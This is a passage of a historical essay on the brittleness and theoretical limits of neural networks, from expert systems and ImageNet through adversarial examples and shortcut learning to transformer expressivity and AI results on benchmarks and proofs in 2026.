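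Mixing old and new examples requires keeping the old ones, which people do not seem to do when they learn something new. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested in 1995 that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new. Their theory implied that the brain might have two memory systems because a single network would forget old learning as it acquired new, but engineers still had to store old examples and train on them again.

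### Brittle expert systems and Holland's cure

While critics called expert systems brittle, connectionists promoted their networks as robust. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between -0.5 and 0.5 to every weight in NETtalk, whose weights averaged 0.8 in size, and performance hardly changed. This shows that the network tolerated internal damage, but not that a network will cope with unfamiliar inputs.

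Expert systems did useful work within their subjects. The program R1, which configured orders for computers, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a history by Russell and Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

Expert systems had trouble with cases at the limits of what their rules covered. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy considered MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera first. MYCIN contained no information about what happens to a patient over time, and it could not recognise that this case was outside its competence. Expert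 systems apply whichever rule matches, without the general knowledge that a human expert can use on reaching the limit of the rules.

Some researchers worried that customers expected too much. At a panel discussion in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among colleagues with more than a few years in the field, and urged them to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. In the same year Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading AI researcher, argued that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. A downturn followed in 1987, when the market for the specialised computers that ran many AI programs collapsed, and much of the expert systems business shrank over the next few years.

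Researchers proposed different ways to fix brittleness. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the missing common sense by hand. The computer scientist John Holland thought that people would never finish adding rules to cover every change in conditions, so the system should learn its own. His essay *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) describes a classifier system, in which many simple rules compete to act. The system uses Holland's genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, to breed new rules from successful ones.

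Holland used a method he called the bucket brigade to decide which rules are successful. Each rule has a strength and bids a share of it for the chance to act. The winning rule gives its bid to the rule whose results it acts on, and only the last rule in the chain receives the reward. Suppose two rules each have a strength of 100 and bid a tenth of it, and the reward is 50. The last rule gives up 10 and receives 50, so its strength rises to 140. Next time it bids 14, so the earlier rule receives 14 instead of 10. Friedberg's machine had credited every instruction in a successful program, including useless ones, but in Holland's method an earlier rule gains only if a rule that acts on its results has strength to pass back.

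The method is slow when chains are long, because the reward moves back only one rule per repetition. With ten rules in a row, the first rule gets no reward until the tenth success. Holland was right that hand-written rules were a poor way to prepare for unforeseen conditions, but classifier systems never replaced expert systems in industry. Most later systems that learn to handle a wide range of situations use neural networks trained on very large amounts of data.

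### Out of favour again

In the 1990s, banks used LeCun's neural networks to read cheques, and TD-Gammon, a neural network program, played backgammon at close to the level of the best human players. Yet Léon Bottou, who worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories, writes that neural network research "died again" after the late 1980s and reappeared two decades later as deep learning (Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*).

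One reason was that backpropagation worked badly in networks with many layers. The error signal shrinks as it passes back, because each layer multiplies it by the slope of a smooth unit, which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are about 1 and each layer has one unit, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this problem in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994 for networks with loops, where every time step acts like another layer.

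Neural networks also had a strong new competitor, the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed at Bell Laboratories. It is a perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense, but its training procedure finds the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two classes. A mathematical shortcut lets it use an enormous number of features without computing each one. Its training problem has no false minima, so the same settings always give the same answer. People chose a neural network's layers, step size and starting weights largely by trial and error.

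In 1995 LeCun, Vapnik and others at Bell Laboratories compared methods by training them on 60,000 handwritten digits and testing them on 10,000 others. A support vector machine whose features were products of up to four pixel values misread 1.1 per cent of the test digits. A neural network called LeNet-4 had the same error rate, although its designers had built knowledge of images into it and the support vector machine would have done equally well with the pixels in a scrambled order. Combining three networks reduced the error rate to 0.7 per cent. A machine with those products as features has an order of at most 4, so it could not compute parity on five inputs, but this limit did not matter for reading digits.

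With the data and computers of 1995, many researchers had little reason to take the trouble to train a neural network. The advantages of networks would grow much larger with more examples and more layers, but few people had the means to discover this.

On 14 March 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed the department, made two bets, each for a dinner, with LeCun as a witness. Jackel bet that within five years there would be a clear theory of why large neural networks worked on large data sets. Vapnik bet that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use networks like those of 1995. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second.

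## Deep learning and the failures that remained, 2012 to 2020

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. The organisers provided about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Entrants could make five guesses for each test image, which counted as an error if all five were wrong. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

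The winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also been trained on a larger set of images. The Toronto group's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports an error rate of 18.2 per cent for a single network, which would still have won by eight points. In a prologue to a later reprint, the group recalled that the leading computer vision conference had recently rejected a paper by LeCun on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

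### What had changed since the 1990s

The Toronto network resembled LeCun's postcode reader but was much larger, with 60 million weights in eight layers. Its first five layers used copied feature detectors in the same way. According to the prologue, deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. The data came from ImageNet, for which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had collected over 15 million images from the web and paid online workers to label them.

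Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games that do many simple calculations at once. It required roughly 4.5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which would have taken the CDC 6600 nearly 5,000 years at its best speed.

The group also used units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of the response is 1 whenever a unit is active, so it no longer shrinks the error signal on its way back through the network, as it had with the smooth units of the 1980s. In a small test, a network with the new units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with older units that had an S-shaped response.

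A network with 60 million weights could memorise 1.2 million images. To prevent this, the group trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on any other particular unit.

Minsky had objected in 1961 that a perceptron could not find better features than the ones it started with. The Toronto network's first layer started with random weights and learned to detect stripes at various angles and blobs of colour. Hawkins, Widrow and Nilsson had all said that nobody knew how to train several layers together. The Toronto network's depth mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. But the designers had chosen the arrangement of copied detectors themselves, as LeCun's group had.

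### Why training did not get stuck

Training the Toronto network still meant hill-climbing, with 60 million parameters to adjust. Minsky and Papert had warned in 1988 that hill-climbing usually fails on large problems, and for years many researchers blamed local minima for such failures.

Training can stall at a point where the error is flat in every direction. Such a point is a local minimum only if the error curves upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards in even one, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and training can continue downhill. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, one flat point in four would be a minimum in a network with two weights, but only about one in 10^30 would be in a network with 100.

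The directions in a real network are not independent, but Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that large networks behave somewhat as if they were. Flat points with a high error are nearly all saddles, and most of the true minima have a low error, so it matters little which minimum training reaches. This fits the finding from the 1980s that extra connections helped networks avoid poor minima.

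In 2018 two groups, led by Simon Du and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, proved that gradient training brings the error on the training examples close to zero if the layers are wide enough. A very wide network has a solution near almost any random starting point, so training barely has to change the weights. Minsky and Papert had written in 1969 that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for layered machines, and these results come close to one. But the proofs required layers far wider than any that people used.

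In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and standard networks still learned nearly all of those labels. The networks could presumably have memorised the real labels too, so the ease of training them does not fully explain why they do well on new images.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, kept a trained network's weights fixed, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network give that label. Backpropagation can guide this search because the chain rule gives gradients for pixels as well as for weights.

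Researchers searched for small changes to a picture that would make a network misclassify it, and they found such changes for every network they studied. They altered photographs that the Toronto network had classified correctly so that it classified them all as ostriches, although the typical change to a pixel was less than 1 per cent of the brightness range. Random changes did far less harm. About half of a set of handwritten digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hard for people to read, whereas small chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero. Networks with other layouts or other training images also misclassified some of the altered pictures, which researchers call adversarial examples.

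Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too close to simple weighted sums, not because they respond too irregularly, as some people had thought. A unit that takes a 100 by 100 picture as input might have 10,000 weights, each +1 or −1. If every input with a positive weight is raised by 0.01 and every other input is lowered by 0.01, nobody would notice the difference, but each change increases the sum, which rises by 100. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel out, and the sum would typically move by about 1.

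In one test, Goodfellow and his colleagues changed the pixels of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The digits remained readable, but the network misclassified 89.4 per cent of them. After they trained a network on altered digits along with ordinary ones, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. They noted that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists such changes, so the weakness comes from training that doesn't require resistance.

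Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defence, but it is only partial. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 30 ImageNet classifiers hardened in this way. On average, they classified 73.1 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and 46.7 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. They were also 8.5 points less accurate on ordinary images than unhardened networks of the same or similar design.

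Classifiers without such training do much worse. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), the accuracy of the image-and-text network CLIP on ImageNet fell from 68.4 per cent to zero under attack. Commercial systems are vulnerable too. For *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers used only publicly available networks to alter a picture of a woman. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking all said that the original and the altered copy showed different people.

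Hardened networks may still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two hardened networks disagree about which of two objects it showed. The four networks they used matched people's choices about half the time, but that average was guaranteed because when two networks give opposite answers, exactly one must match the person. A better test used 17 other hardened networks on the same images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

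### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for failures that, unlike adversarial examples, need no adversary. They collected 10,000 new test images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used. The images came from about the same years as ImageNet's, and online workers checked them in the same way. Every classifier they tried was less accurate on the new images than on the original test set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83 per cent to 72 per cent.

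The obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test images. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The choice of images mattered much more. For each image, Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers agreed that it showed the named object, and they built three test sets from the same pool:

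| How they chose the new images | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers were brittle even under mild changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, thought most of the drop came from the matching. They compared it to trying to match rigged coins, which always land heads, with coins from a fair pile. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads every time, the two sets will have identical records, but about half of the fair coins will land tails on the next flip.

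In the same way, an unclear photograph can get high agreement by chance when only about ten workers see it. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, and agreement averaged 85.2 per cent for the original images but 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop they studied.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) offered another explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Many photographs show several objects, but the test accepts only one name. They report that the gap shrinks substantially when the scoring allows for this. They cite an estimate that 30.0 per cent of images in the old set and 34.4 per cent in the new one show several objects. That difference alone could account for at most about four points of the gap, unless the new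 pictures also contain more objects each.

Neither explanation fully resolves the problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, so whatever makes the new images harder seems to affect networks more than people.

The raw gap remains. In the 2026 comparison that included CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on ImageNet scored 81.3 per cent on the old test and 70.6 per cent on the new one. But these scores are now less informative about the networks, because so many of the labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 images of the original test and found about 12 per cent of the labels incorrect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the corrections to examine the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong.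 Of those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, and only 11 per cent showed a single, correctly labelled object that every classifier had missed. On the new test, 67 per cent of the images that every classifier got wrong had wrong labels.

### Shortcuts

A network can also get the right answer for a bad reason. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. A network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so it could do well at detecting pneumonia by recognising the hospital.

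The researchers measured how often a network ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. On new X-rays from the same two hospitals the figure was 93 per cent, but at a third hospital it was 82 per cent. Ranking the X-rays from the first two hospitals by hospital alone would have scored 86 per cent.

This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the answer. Training reduces the error using whatever cues work, and the error doesn't indicate which cue people had in mind. A test set collected in the same way doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives shortcut learning as the reason deep networks make unpredictable errors when conditions differ from those in training.

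Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet tended to recognise objects by surface texture rather than shape, and that this habit came largely from the training images. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, but a standard network did so only 22 per cent of the time. The same kind of network chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time after training on images repainted in random styles, which made texture useless as a clue.

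Training a network further on one kind of image can still make it worse at recognising others. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, further training on ImageNet photographs raised CLIP's score on them from 68.4 to 81.3 per cent, but lowered its score on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 77.6 to 65.6 per cent. The network may have come to rely on cues that work only in photographs, or the new training may have overwritten older learning, a problem described in 1989 as catastrophic interference. Averaging the weights from before and after the extra training brought the score on renditions back up to 75.1 per cent and raised the score on photographs to 82.5 per cent.

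Volkov and colleagues found signs that networks also depend on an object's surroundings. When they cropped the images tightly around each object, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 58.0 per cent. When they kept as much background as possible but no other labelled object, it scored 77.8 per cent. Part of the loss must come from the crops themselves, since many show small objects and the classifier had trained on whole pictures. Gemma 4, a general text-and-image model, lost only about 16 percentage points on the tight crops.

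### Marcus's critique

In January 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten limits of deep networks. Marcus argued that they needed enormous numbers of examples, could not distinguish causes from correlations, and worked reliably only while the world resembled their training data. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, he thought the networks had no natural way to represent structures with parts, such as a clause inside a sentence.

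One of Marcus's examples was the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. One network seemed to have learned to tunnel through the wall. But when other researchers moved the paddle up slightly, a similar network played badly, which suggests that it had not learned a general concept of a wall or a tunnel. Marcus thought deep learning might be approaching its limits, but he wanted to combine it with programs that manipulate symbols rather than abandon it.

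Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, replied that Marcus had barely discussed successes such as translation, and that networks learn useful internal representations as well as links between inputs and outputs. LeCun had argued in a 2017 debate with Marcus that machines should start with as little built-in structure as possible. Bengio, who debated Marcus in 2019, agreed that the networks of the time lacked much of what deliberate reasoning requires, but expected to add it by extending deep learning.

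For image recognition, Marcus was right that networks fail when conditions change, and later work has reduced these failures without ending them. He was wrong that progress was about to stall, since the best ImageNet score rose from about 83 per cent in 2018 to 91.0 per cent in 2022, according to Bunzel. His complaint that networks need too many examples was half right. CLIP, released in 2021, could identify what most ImageNet photographs showed without training on ImageNet's labels, but only after learning from 400 million other pictures with captions.

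## The old limits tested on language models, 2020 to 2026

Nearly all the leading language models of the 2020s are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant each position in the text is to each other position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the lists. A small network with hidden units then processes each average, and the next layer does the same with the new lists. Backpropagation trains all the layers together. To produce text, a language model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

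A transformer processes all the positions in a text at the same time, through a fixed number of layers. A longer text therefore gets more computation but no more sequential steps. Minsky and Papert had asked what a perceptron can compute by collecting all its evidence at once, and theorists asked the same about transformers, using the same two problems.

### Parity in one pass

Hahn (2019) proved the first limits in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The strongest concern hard attention, a simplified version of attention in which the network copies the list with the highest score instead of averaging. For any transformer of this kind, someone who knows the weights can fix a small share of the bits in a long input so that the answer depends on at most c of the others, where c is the same for every input length.

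Suppose c is 50, the input has 1,000 bits, and 100 of them are fixed. Then at least 850 of the 900 free bits have no effect on the transformer's answer. Changing any one of these bits changes the parity but not the answer, so the transformer must be wrong either before or after the change.

The proof removes one layer at a time. Hard attention always selects the highest score, so a few fixed bits with high scores can keep it from selecting the others. The proof does not work for some questions, such as whether all the bits are on. A transformer can answer that question by looking for a bit that is off, and fixing a single bit at "off" determines the answer.

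Real transformers take weighted averages over positions in the input. If 1,000 positions have equal weights, changing the bit at one of them moves the average by only a thousandth of the change at that position. Hahn also derived limits for this case, but they need an extra assumption about how smoothly the network responds. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed that ordinary transformers can represent parity. They set the weights of a small one by hand so that it gives the correct parity for inputs of any length, and used a standard rescaling step to keep its confidence from fading on long inputs.

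Parity is still hard for transformers to learn. In the same year, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On parity, the best transformer was right 52.0 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A simple recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time and keeps a state as it goes, was right every time. It only has to learn when to reverse its state, while a transformer that answers in one pass has to learn a way to count over the whole string. Both kinds of network have weights that would solve the problem, but only the recurrent network learned them in training.

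### Connectivity and the number of layers

Theorists usually study connectedness on graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with lines between some of them. They ask whether a route along the lines leads from one given vertex to another. A figure on a retina is a special case in which the vertices are the lit points and a line joins each pair of neighbours.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that threshold units can solve in a fixed number of layers, provided the number of units grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Parity is in this class, as Minsky and Papert's own layered network shows. If a common conjecture is true, connectivity on general graphs is outside it, so no such transformer can solve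 connectivity for graphs of every size.

A transformer needs only a little extra depth to work out whether two vertices in a graph are connected. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) built one that doubles the length of the routes it can find in each round. It starts with the lines between pairs of vertices. If one line joins A to B and another joins B to C, the first round finds that C is within two steps of A. The second round joins two-step routes into four-step routes, and the third reaches eight steps. Each round takes two layers and the set-up takes 20, so a transformer with d layers can handle any graph with up to 2^((d − 20)/2) vertices. That is 1,024 vertices with 40 layers and about a million with 60. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford and colleagues (2024) also found that it is enough for depth to grow with the logarithm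 of the graph's size, including for testing whether a whole graph is connected.

Minsky and Papert had called connectedness inherently serial. They were right that a fixed amount of parallel work doesn't seem to be enough, but the doubling method needs only ten rounds for 1,024 vertices, while following a route one vertex at a time might take a thousand steps. Each round takes a lot of parallel work, though, because trying every vertex as the halfway point for every pair means checking about a billion combinations.

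The conjecture behind the fixed-depth limit may be false. Experts have been wrong about a related one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain problems must grow exponentially with their size. Researchers had relied on it for 25 years when models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

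Another result, which went the way theorists expected, concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. The permanent is like the determinant but with no minus signs. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof, released by Anthropic in November, that computing the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications. For an n by n table, the number needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. The proof addresses an algebraic counterpart of the famous question of whether P equals NP, which itself remains open.

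Direct proofs of what circuits cannot do have been rare. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a possible one in a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. Independent specialists have yet to confirm it. If it is correct, the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Earlier proofs for general circuits and problems of this sort had reached only linear growth. Because so little has been proved, the connectivity limit has to rely on a conjecture.

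Transformers also do not always learn the methods they can represent. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that, with L layers, can tell whether vertices up to 3^L steps apart are connected. With two layers, the limit is nine steps. When most training graphs were within this range, the network learned the correct method. When too many were beyond it, the network learned a shortcut, counting the lines at each vertex, because vertices with many lines are more likely to be connected. The paper also cites experiments in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, but the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew.

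### Writing the steps down

A language model can work around its fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps. For example, to find whether the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 has an odd or even number of 1s, the model can write down after each bit whether the count so far is odd (1) or even (0) before answering.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
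| Running answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each running answer is the exclusive-or of the previous one and the new bit. This turns a problem that depended on six inputs at once into a chain of problems with two inputs each, and a string of 1,000 bits only makes the chain longer. With every token it writes, the model gets another pass through all its layers and can read the earlier results. The text serves the same purpose as the single bit of memory in the serial parity program that Minsky and Papert compared with the perceptron. Their program for connectedness had to remember two positions in the picture, which a model could also write down.

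In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Hahn cites an earlier proof that a transformer allowed an unlimited number of such steps can do anything a Turing machine can. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a slightly idealised transformer can solve any problem a finite-state machine can, including parity, if the number of steps is proportional to the input's length. If the number of steps grows as a power of the length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a power of the length. Depth still matters. Sanford and colleagues proved lower bounds on how large a one-layer transformer must be to solve connectivity, even when it writes out steps.

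These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but if the weights are slightly off, errors become likely over a long chain of steps. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right is about 37 per cent. The final parity would be right about 57 per cent of the time, because an even number of mistakes cancels out. Cem Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that simply training transformers on short problems left them poor at longer ones, whatever the size of the model. Showing a large pretrained model a few worked examples with the steps written out helped dramatically.

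At first, people had to ask language models to write out their reasoning steps. Since 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Proofs that a machine can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

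The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Alpöge wrote no conventional paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, and Claude proposed and developed arguments, increasingly on its own. By the end Claude had far surpassed him, and he says he does not yet understand the whole proof. Specialists confirmed the next day that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof used no unproven assumptions.

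This is far removed from telling a left-hand square from a right-hand one. It also answers the worry that even rare mistakes would ruin a long chain of steps. A model that made an average of one mistake per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without any. But Lean rejects faulty steps and lets the model try again, so the model only needs to get each step right eventually.

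The same combination works on software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, explains the method. Programmers already test such libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned these tests into exact specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version safe. Ordinary testing had missed one bug, in an image decoder, because it showed up only with an input of about 64 megabytes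 and more than two gigabytes of memory.

The guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof, and so far only programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated version of one type of chip. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that somebody has to specify how any program should behave before anyone can prove that it does so, and that designers cannot foresee everything users will do. Most software comes with no agreed statement of what to prove, whereas mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before 2026.

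### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, measure how well a system handles puzzles it has never seen. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the original scoring, which compared a model with the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model scored (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for the level. People had solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1 per cent overall.

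The scores then rose very fast. In the table, the first column of scores comes from ARC Prize's standard set-up, and the second comes from set-ups that carried the model's reasoning over from one move to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
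| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The July scores for GPT-5.6 Sol puzzled its makers, because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about graphs. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company traced the problem to memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official set-up threw away the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material when there was too much of it. (Tripling to 38.3 per cent implies a starting score of about 13 per cent, so OpenAI's own baseline must have been higher than the official 7.8.)

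The September results allow a cleaner comparison, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both set-ups at the same levels of effort. By then the standard set-up let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort with notes alone. When its full reasoning was kept, it scored above 98 per cent at both levels, and the runs cost less.

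Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the score to the harness, the software around the model. This is right for some harnesses. The Decoder describes one, handmade for a game its designers knew, that took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent on that game and left it at zero on an unfamiliar one. But the harness that took Astra to 99.9 per cent stores the model's own reasoning and does not supply a strategy. Chollet drew the same distinction in July when he ruled out software containing knowledge of the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use.

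So the gap in the September scores has little to do with what the weights can represent, since the weights were the same in both columns. Minsky and Papert's program for connectedness would also fail if someone erased its record of where the scan had paused. Training may still close part of the gap by teaching models to keep better notes, as Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2 per cent in the standard set-up suggests.

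The older ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles, has largely stopped being difficult. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in the results announced on 4 December 2026. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### Uneven reliability

Changing the wording of a problem used to be an easy way to make a language model fail. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took school arithmetic problems and added remarks that didn't affect the answers. In one problem, the task was to work out how many kiwis somebody had picked, and the added remark was that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, depending on the model. These failures were brittleness in the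 strict sense, because the models could solve the original problems.

Those models are now outdated, but a milder form of the same weakness appeared in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was to be expected if Anthropic had trained the model on games of the same type. A couple of games are too few to confirm that explanation, but the results suggest that some of the July gains on ARC-AGI-3 were narrower than they looked.

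Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it reviewed the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule to look at. It was evidently good at checking a stated rule but much less reliable at working out which rule the programmers had in mind. Metz describes the same gap in software verification.

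Newer models are better at this too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug without help, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Transformers can clearly do better, so the weakness seems to come from training or scale. However, the bugs had been published, and models that had read about them probably scored higher as a result. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, the recent models recalled most of those disclosed before 2025. Nine bugs were unknown to every model. Mythos 5.2 found five of these nine, compared with ten of the other twelve, though the numbers are small and the nine may have been harder to find.

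It is harder to say how far ability in mathematics carries over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Answers in mathematics and programming can be tested quickly and exactly, unlike the results of most work, including wedding planning. Metz notes that models learn to write better Lean by trial and error, which requires such a test.

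### Did the early critics turn out to be wrong?

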